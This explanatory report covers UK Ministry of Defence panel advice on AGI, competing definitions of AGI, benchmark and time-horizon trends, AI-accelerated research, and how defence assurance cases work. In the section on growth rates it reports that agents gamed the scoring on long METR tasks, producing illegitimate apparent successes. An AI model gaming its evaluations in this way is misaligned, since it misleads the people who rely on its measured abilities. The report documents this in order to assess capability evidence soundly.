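# Artificial General Intelligence, AI Assurance and Human Control in Defence

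## The advice given to the UK Ministry of Defence, and the background to it

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) held its eleventh meeting on 3 December 2025. Officials were preparing to update the ministry's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) and asked what the new version should cover. Panel members said, among other things, that it should recognise "technological developments which point towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" and what AGI could mean for AI assurance and human control. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. AI assurance means establishing justified confidence that an AI system is fit for a stated use. Meaningful human control means enough human involvement to direct a system, intervene in what it does and answer for the result.

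The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) contain one sentence of advice on AGI, attributed to panel members collectively. It comes with no reason, definition of AGI or forecast of when AGI might arrive. The date of the minutes is Wednesday 3 December in the heading and 4 December in the file name. The minutes list the advice under opportunities for clarification and better communication, not under challenges and risks. The members seem to have wanted the policy's account of AI to acknowledge where the technology appears to be heading. They did not call AGI imminent or ask for any new test or restriction to deal with it.

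### Models, agents, decision support and weapons

A model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. A large language model, the kind inside ChatGPT, by itself only takes in text and produces text. An AI agent combines a model with tools, memory and a control loop so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

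The panel had spent most of its previous meeting, in February 2025, on agents. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for that meeting, the guest speaker, Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, gave examples including agents that plan and book holidays and agents that read incoming email and can decline requests. He also mentioned AutoGPT, an early agent whose user still had to authorise every action.

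A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or recommends information for a person making a decision. In targeting, it might flag a vehicle as a likely threat, and an officer would then choose whether to attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Whether a model is part of a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon depends as much on how people use it as on the model itself. The same language model can draft options for a staff officer or, with different software around it, carry them out.

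### The rest of the advice

The Ministry of Defence minutes contain a warning about hype two bullet points above the AGI sentence. Citing the "AI hype cycle", members suggested that the new document clarify its definitions of AI to avoid "AI washing", which usually means passing off ordinary software as AI. They worried that overpromising would tire users out. AGI is a little odd on the same list, since few terms in the field attract more hype. The two requests are compatible only if the ministry states what it means by AGI and what evidence would point towards it, neither of which the members specified.

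They also asked the ministry to explain the terms "AI assurance" and "Responsible AI". Officials had published a directive with a chapter on AI assurance only a year earlier, but the request suggests that readers still did not agree on what the term meant.

The members did want the policy to name agentic AI among its challenges, together with cyber security, though they conceded that any such list dates quickly. The panel therefore treated agents as a present problem and AGI as where the technology was heading. The discussion at the February meeting is probably the closest thing to a rationale for connecting the two. Steven Meers of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research arm, had shown the panel a framework adapted from a DeepMind paper. It classifies agents by their capability, how narrow or general their tasks are, and how much autonomy people give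 them. Nick Colosimo of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had said that "unbounded agency would create unbounded risk", and had described engineering remedies such as independent safeguards and checks that run while a system operates. The Ministry of Defence minutes also record a remark that existing validation methods and benchmarks were not yet effective for testing a range of performances. Colosimo attended both meetings, but no written record links the December sentence to him or to these presentations.

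Members wanted the updated policy to focus on the ethical risks of *not* using AI, while still considering problems such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They described ethics as an enabler because they believed clear boundaries let people decide with confidence and move faster.

Their advice on human control was more concrete than their advice on AGI. They said AI might give people fewer opportunities to meaningfully influence a system's output, so the ministry should establish ways for people to disagree with the machine. Participants had made much the same point about agents in February, when they asked what training would enable a person to disagree with one.

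In December, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave a talk on decision-support systems in targeting. Such a system can mistake a civilian for a fighter. Blanchard argued that the error does harm only if a person both accepts it as true and acts on it, so reducing the risk depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. In the discussion afterwards, participants thought that focusing on isolated examples missed the longer-term trend. If organisations come to handle legal checks and ethical reviews through systems designed around machine requirements, human oversight could gradually become secondary. Participants also pointed out that software used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it, and they wanted future doctrine to consider how to trace which AI systems had informed which smaller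 actions.

The argument about gradual change does not depend on AGI. It may still be the best explanation in the minutes of why a trend towards more capable systems would matter for human control, because the erosion it describes could happen without a threshold being crossed or a single dramatic advance.

### The panel's standing

The Ministry of Defence asked the panel for expert advice, scrutiny and challenge, but its terms of reference gave it no decision-making authority or formal place among the department's boards (Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Expert Advisory Panel TORs*, 2020). The chair was responsible for advising ministers and was to be the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant. Sir Stephen Lovegrove held that post and chaired the panel's meeting on 1 March 2021 (Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2021). The second permanent secretary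 later became the usual chair.

On its web page about the panel, the Ministry of Defence says the panel was established in 2021 and meets several times a year. More than nine months passed between the tenth and eleventh meetings, and at the eleventh, members asked to meet more often.

Six outside members came in December 2025. Besides Colosimo, they were:

- Peter Lee, professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth
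- Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, managing director of the firm DIEM Analytics
- Richard Moyes, co-founder of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons
- Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, who is also an ethics fellow for Dstl
- Merel Ekelhof, who works in the US Department of Defense's digital and AI office and attended in a personal capacity

All six had sat on the panel since at least 2022. Tim Dafforn, the ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the meeting as a stand-in, and the ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future. Chris Moore-Bick attended as head of the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the team handling the policy update. Few other senior military or policy staff attended. The two lieutenant generals and two directors general named in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024) were all absent.

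The group has expertise in military ethics, arms control and defence engineering. By their listed affiliations, none of the six worked for a company that builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their sentence on AGI therefore deserves weight as a judgment about what defence policy should address, but much less as evidence about where the technology is going.

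### The policy under revision

The ministry published the policy that the panel was discussing in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. In the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), officials committed the armed forces to wide use of AI and set out five ethical principles, which apply from the back office to the battlefield:

- Human-centricity: the ministry must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, throughout its life. "People" here includes civilians and the targets of military action.
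- Responsibility: humans answer for what a system does, and the ministry must define the means by which they control it.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers must build in ways to make that possible.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible for a system must act to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended bias and harm, including when the system changes or moves to a new use.
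- Reliability: a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Assurance and human control, the two subjects in the AGI sentence, correspond fairly directly to these principles. Assurance is how the ministry would show that a system meets the reliability principle. It also supports the principle of understanding, which includes a duty to verify that systems work as intended. Human control falls under the principle of responsibility, by which the official who holds the safety duty for a system should accept it only if satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. The statement does not mention AGI, but it already contained some of the panel's other advice. Officials had written in 2022 that there are cases where "it might be unethical not to use AI".

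The Ministry of Defence did not rule out using AI in weapons. It said that the United Kingdom has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, and that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. Setting the system's operational parameters beforehand can be enough, without live supervision. The ministry gave the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. As of June 2022, the panel had helped to write the ethical principles but had not worked on policy for autonomous weapons or on the department's AI safety policy. When its members raised assurance and human control in December 2025, at least some of what they raised concerned matters that the ministry had previously handled without them.

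Officials turned the principles into requirements for project teams, including some on assurance, in a directive called JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936). The November 2024 version is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Its cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to comply with it were still in development.

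JSP 936 defines AI broadly, as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do so. Its diagram of typical techniques includes both large language models and linear regression, a statistical method that long predates computers. The definition does not distinguish narrow systems from general ones. Officials instead set the directive's scope by use and risk. It covers a language model in a human resources application, but not a common office tool such as Microsoft's Copilot where the output carries little risk. This rule works as long as people know what a tool is for. Anyone who expects systems to become more general has a reason to reconsider it, though no panel member is on record as making that argument.

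The update was still pending in the summer of 2026, when the ministry's leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" in a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). John Healey, who had signed the letter as defence secretary, then resigned. Dan Jarvis succeeded him briefly before Wes Streeting took the post, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). The new government has kept up the pace, forming partnerships on military AI with Ukraine in August and the United States in September. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argued that the government should pair this investment with mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use AI.

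The ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review by November 2026. No revised version or minutes of a twelfth panel meeting appear to be public. The panel may never hold a twelfth meeting, because according to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, the ministry has replaced it with a new AI Expert Advisory Group. If so, the people who gave the advice on AGI no longer have a standing forum for pressing it, and the officials who draft the new policy will decide whether to keep the sentence.

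## What counts as artificial general intelligence, and whether current trends lead there

The panel referred to developments that "point towards" AGI. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this claim about direction, as AI models are improving quickly at a widening range of intellectual work. It is a much weaker guide to when AGI might arrive or how it would perform in war. Whether the best models of late 2026 already qualify as AGI depends on which current definition is used.

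### The main kinds of definition

The disagreement is clear in the case of a model that proves open mathematical theorems but fails visual questions that most people find easy. Such a model is plausible, since AI models proved several famous open theorems in the autumn of 2026 and models still misread simple images.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, first published by Morris and colleagues in 2023, grades a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" AGI at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" AGI at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everybody. The general-purpose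 systems of around 2024 reached only "Emerging", the grade below Competent. Narrow systems have a separate scale with the same grades, on which AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso.

Under this framework, the theorem-prover excels at mathematics, but its overall grade depends on the list of tasks. The threshold covers "most" tasks, so a model can fail at vision and still pass if visual tasks are a small part of the list. Intelligence analysts who study satellite images would write a different list from mathematicians. The common shorthand for AGI also refers to "most" cognitive tasks without specifying the list.

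*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of AGI definition. It rates the DeepMind framework highly for treating generality explicitly, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified more fully. It also finds no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing new benchmarks, and notes that benchmark selection and certification remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework. This should matter to a defence ministry because the laboratory belongs to a company that sells AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separately object that the framework treats generality as binary, either narrow or general, a criticism that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes. They prefer five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how diverse those tasks are. The theorem-prover would presumably fall near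 the middle of that scale.

A different approach starts from what psychologists know about human abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built up over about a century by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100:

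- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving stored memories accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI models on a scale where 100 means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for vision, and zero for storing long-term memories.

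The theorem-prover clearly fails this test. A model with GPT-5's score for vision could not get above 94 even if it were perfect at everything else. Proving an open theorem would not raise the score, because the mathematics section only covers what an educated adult might know, up to calculus. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in that section about a year before AI's most striking mathematical results. The score is useful for locating a model's weaknesses, but it captures almost none of its strengths beyond the human norm.

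It also depends on taking a plain average, which lets a strong ability compensate for a weak one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative that penalises imbalance. Under a geometric mean, for instance, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero because its score for memory is zero. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, argues more broadly that existing measures don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a new taxonomy of cognitive abilities, so this approach still has no single agreed list.

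Other definitions concern the work AI could take over. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The theorem-prover could do a lot of desk work but would struggle in jobs that involve inspecting things, so it would probably fall short of "most". A narrower standard is whether AI could replace the people who do AI research. The theorem-prover might meet that standard much sooner, since AI research consists largely of reading, mathematics and code. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

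Defining AGI by whether it can substitute for human work has the advantage of measuring consequences. But substitution can lag behind capability by years, because firms adopt technology slowly and the law may require a person to do the job. The definition also suits the armed forces badly, because most military work has no market price. Hendrycks and colleagues say their own score does not directly predict automation, and it leaves out physical skills. A system that scored 80 could transform the work of a headquarters, while even a score of 100 would not guarantee much help to an infantry section.

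An official looking at a single model could therefore defend almost any answer about AGI, from "already here" to "not close". This is a reason to distrust any statement about AGI that doesn't define the term, though not to give up on the concept.

### Autonomy, reliability and superintelligence

Generality is the range of things a system can do, and autonomy is how much it does without a person's approval. A naval mine that detonates when a ship passes is highly autonomous but not general. A chatbot that answers questions about law, cooking and engine repair is fairly general, but has no autonomy if it can only display text. The DeepMind framework therefore grades autonomy separately, whereas OpenAI's charter makes "highly autonomous" part of the definition. By the charter's definition, a very capable model under tight human supervision isn't AGI, even if the supervision could be removed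 quickly.

A percentile shows how a system's performance compares with that of people, but not how reliable the system is, including how often it fails, whether the failures are predictable and how bad they are. Some definitions of AGI include reliability. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites a 2022 definition from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". A model that usually performs brilliantly but occasionally makes absurd mistakes might qualify under the DeepMind levels, but would not under Marcus's definition.

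Superintelligence usually means intelligence well beyond the human range. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a technology executive who describes it as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". This roughly corresponds to DeepMind's Superhuman level, three grades above Competent AGI. But one of the definitions in the 2025 collection sets the threshold for AGI itself at outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which most people in the field would call superintelligence. Two officials discussing AGI may therefore mean different things, one a system comparable to a capable graduate and the other a system beyond any human expert.

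### The problem in American law

The United States has already legislated about AGI without defining it. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee whose duties include developing a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

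Deciding whether a system is approaching AGI is harder than deciding whether it has achieved it, because the committee needs a measure of distance as well as a threshold, and the result depends on which measure it uses. GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' average, but would be at zero by a geometric average. Congress may have left the term open deliberately, so that the committee could settle on a meaning as the technology developed. The committee could still write its own definition, but until it does, nobody outside can tell which systems the policy is supposed to cover.

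The vocabulary has since become more confused. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that directs federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their communications and policy documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. It defines super intelligence using the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. A spam filter meets this definition, and arguably so does linear regression, which the Ministry of Defence includes among AI techniques in JSP 936.

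The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language for a federal definition of the term. Giella found that by early December several departments were using both vocabularies, sometimes on the same web page. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a language model close to real superintelligence, in which case the abbreviation would mean different things in Congress and the executive branch.

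British officials who work with American documents can therefore no longer tell how capable a system is from the label "super intelligence". A US agency may use the term for a frontier model or a spreadsheet tool, so readers will have to look at the system itself.

### How fast measured abilities are rising

The argument that current trends lead to AGI needs three premises: that measured abilities are rising fast across many kinds of task, that whatever is causing the rise will continue, and that the measurements reflect what matters in practice, which for a defence ministry is performance in the field.

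The most widely quoted measurement is the task time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, devised it to compare very different models on one scale. METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security whose results a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations as the human time, and uses estimates for the rest. It then runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time.

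The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near certainty on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of success and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half. So h is the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

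METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the agent does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

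GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file as of October 2026, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. That is the latest firm value. METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, but warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as improving fast and getting harder to measure.

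The measured growth rate depends on the starting date and the tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the frontier horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days counting from 2023 and every 89 days counting from 2024. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 without any change in the models. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times. Metavert reports that when reviewers checked tasks longer than eight hours, they judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had gamed the scoring. The data are therefore weakest where the curve is steepest, but no plausible correction would eliminate the growth from minutes to hours.

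The Ministry of Defence probably also took its figure from METR. In the June 2026 letter on AI, the ministry's leaders told staff that "AI model capabilities" were "now doubling every four months". They cited no source, but the closest match is METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, which is 131 days, or 4.3 months. (Metavert gives a slightly later fit of 129 days.) If so, the ministry turned a measure of the length of software tasks that an agent can do half the time into a claim about capabilities in general. It also left out the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about three and a half months to a little over five. A doubling of task length is not a doubling of ability in any ordinary sense, and certainly not of what a model can do with a radar picture.

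The letter also included a forecast, attributed only to "some", that by the end of 2027 AI would complete in hours tasks that take software engineers weeks. The METR trend implies roughly the same. If the length of task AI can complete was twelve hours in February 2026 and doubles every 129 days, it will reach about 500 hours, or twelve working weeks, by the end of 2027. The forecast is a reasonable extrapolation, but it applies only to software.

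Scores on other tests have risen at least as fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*), people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

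Both results are evidence of rapid progress on problems designed to resist memorisation. The 30-point difference between them is evidence that a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it. A statement that the model scores 70% or 100% is incomplete without a description of the setup, and anyone who buys a system built on that model will get a setup that differs from both.

One objection is that progress is uneven. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, although it has found similar exponential trends in other domains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), by a team at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right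 consistently over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text.

The 86% figure implies more errors than models make in ordinary use, because the questions came from known failures. The drop in score when a model must be right every time matters more. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time, so requiring consistency makes even a small error rate conspicuous. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and obscure its worst.

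This is stronger evidence against uniform progress than against broad progress. Five models answered at least 96% of questions chosen to be difficult for models, which would be unexpected if abilities were rising only in mathematics and code. The gap in vision could close quickly, as the one on ARC-AGI-3 did, or it could persist, and results from a single exam cannot show which will happen.

### Whether the causes will persist

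Progress so far has come from more computing power, better methods and, increasingly, AI's own contribution to AI research. Growth in computing power has slowed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If capabilities depend on exponential growth in computing power, this slowdown should eventually make them improve more slowly.

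It had not done so by the autumn of 2026. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

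METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

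The estimate warrants caution because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggested that the figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The index also has no natural unit, so twice the rate of growth doesn't mean twice the usefulness. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR itself would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

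Anthropic's safety policy has a capability threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a level that triggers a decision agreed in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

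In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without help, the research tasks that its staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

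A doubling in seven months is impressive, but it depends partly on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. As they learn what agents are good at, they may assign more suitable tasks, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the model. Or they may become more ambitious and assign harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. In either case, people still do the work that agents do badly, and that work can come to limit the whole process. If an agent made half of a project ten times faster and did not affect the other half, the project would still take 55% of the original time.

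Slower growth in computing power is a weaker objection for the next year or two than it first appears, because another cause has been making up for it, but the objection is stronger over a longer period. AI that does research still needs computers to run experiments, and slower growth in chip sales may not have had its full effect yet. Past data can't settle whether progress will slow. METR prefers an exponential fit to its time-horizon data because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it also points out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. Small differences in the data then produce very different predictions about where growth levels off.

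Experts were divided even before the results of late 2026. In its 2025 Presidential Panel report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About three quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They could still have expected AGI to arrive soon through new approaches, and METR and OpenAI have been measuring the use of AI to find these. Later in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI specialists, economists and forecasters which of three scenarios the world would most resemble by 2030. On average, they gave a probability of somewhat less than a quarter to the fastest scenario, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks.

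Some forecasts have shortened since then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged METR's findings several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Many readers had considered that scenario extreme. By his "naive extrapolation", full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help, could be less than a year away. He also listed ways this could be wrong, including mistaken estimates, unforeseen bottlenecks and a decision to stop. He wrote that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines, but this is one commentator's impression.

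Planners can reasonably conclude that AGI, by some definitions, is possible before 2030, and that a policy meant to last several years has to allow for it. The evidence does not support a confident date. Over the past two years, extrapolating from trends has predicted progress more accurately than scepticism has, which is a reason to give the trend more weight than the 2025 academic survey would suggest.

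### Whether the measures track performance in the field

The third premise is the weakest. METR designed its tasks to be self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scorable. It acknowledges that most real work is messier, that agents did worse on its messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The human completion times come from contractors new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire, rather than an experienced employee, could do in two hours.

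One comparison suggests how large the difference might be. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents, presumably built on stronger models, succeeded 46% of the time on tasks from the company's own research that were estimated to take a person only two to four hours. The models, tasks and estimates of human time all differ, so the ratio is not a reliable measurement. But the result is in the direction METR would predict, even at a software company whose staff know how to use agents as well as anyone does.

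Military work often differs even more from the benchmark. Opponents jam sensors, feed in false information and change tactics once a system becomes predictable. There may be no second attempt, and nobody may be able to check the answer for weeks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the models failed most at visual perception, which matters here because much military AI interprets images. None of the four areas the ministry has given its new AI taskforce, which range from intelligence fusion to drone swarms, consists mainly of well-defined software problems.

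An agent's time horizon is much shorter at high reliability than at 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. On the logistic curve, its 99% horizon would then be about one two-hundredth of the 50% figure, so a 12-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to under four minutes at 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If they do, they will double about as often but from a far lower starting point, and an armed force that needs 99% reliability will wait years longer than one that accepts 50%.

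The objection does not apply to all military work, some of which resembles METR's tasks. Cyber security is one of the three main subjects of those tasks, and finding a flaw in software is much the same problem in military and civilian work. Logistics software, simulation and the drafting of staff papers are also close to tasks that models already do well. The trend is therefore informative about headquarters and cyber units, but of little use in assessing a targeting system that has to recognise a damaged vehicle through smoke.

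## What assurance means in defence and what testing can show

Before an armed force relies on a system, it needs to know whether that version, used by particular people for a particular job, will work well enough. Assurance is meant to answer that question. Most of the evidence comes from tests, which can establish less than people tend to assume. A benchmark score, for example, records only what a model did on one set of problems.

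### Assurance, testing and certification

Assurance requires justified confidence because a few good demonstrations can make people confident even in an unreliable system. It also requires a stated use because a system fit for planning exercises may be unfit for war. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence adds that confidence must be in proportion to how heavily people rely on the system.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse with assurance. Testing generates data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation compares the data with stated criteria. The decision to field the system, usually made by someone outside the test organisation, is based on the evaluation as well as operational need, cost and schedule. A commander could reasonably field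 a system with modest assurance if the alternative were worse, provided the commander knew how limited the assurance was.

Certification is a formal statement by an authority that a system, or the process behind it, meets a standard. A system can be certified without much assurance. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave the example of airliners, which were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Nobody could demonstrate that figure for software, so the certification guidelines asked manufacturers for good engineering practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed.

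### An assurance case for a convoy planner

An assurance case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument linking the evidence to the claims. Suppose the British Army buys an AI system that proposes routes for supply convoys. JSP 936 covers logistics planning, and its chapter on assurance uses route planning as an example.

"The planner is reliable" would be too vague a claim to test. As the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains, no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. A better one would be that for convoys of up to 20 trucks, on surveyed roads, with map data less than a day old, the planner proposes an unusable route less than once in 1,000 requests. The conditions before the number describe the operating envelope: the declared tasks, conditions and limits within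 which the ministry approves the system for use. (JSP 936 calls it the operational design domain.)

To gather evidence, the project team might replay 3,000 past requests through the planner and have experienced transport officers judge each proposed route. The team might also run the planner in a simulator and drive a few dozen of the routes on exercise.

The argument has to explain why those results are evidence of how the planner will perform in service. The team must show that the roads, vehicles, weather and requests in the tests resemble the ones the planner will meet, that the officers would have recognised a bad route, and that the Army will install the version the team tested. Suppose the past requests came from exercises in Britain and the Army then deploys to eastern Europe during the spring thaw. The test results are still accurate and the claim may be true, but the results no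 longer support it. Richard and colleagues are most concerned about this kind of failure, because claims and evidence look like assurance even without a sound argument.

The argument is harder to make in war because an opponent can adapt to the planner. If the planner reliably prefers the fastest road, an opponent who watches it for a few weeks will know where to wait. Replaying old requests cannot reveal this problem because no opponent had yet had the chance to study the planner when those requests were made.

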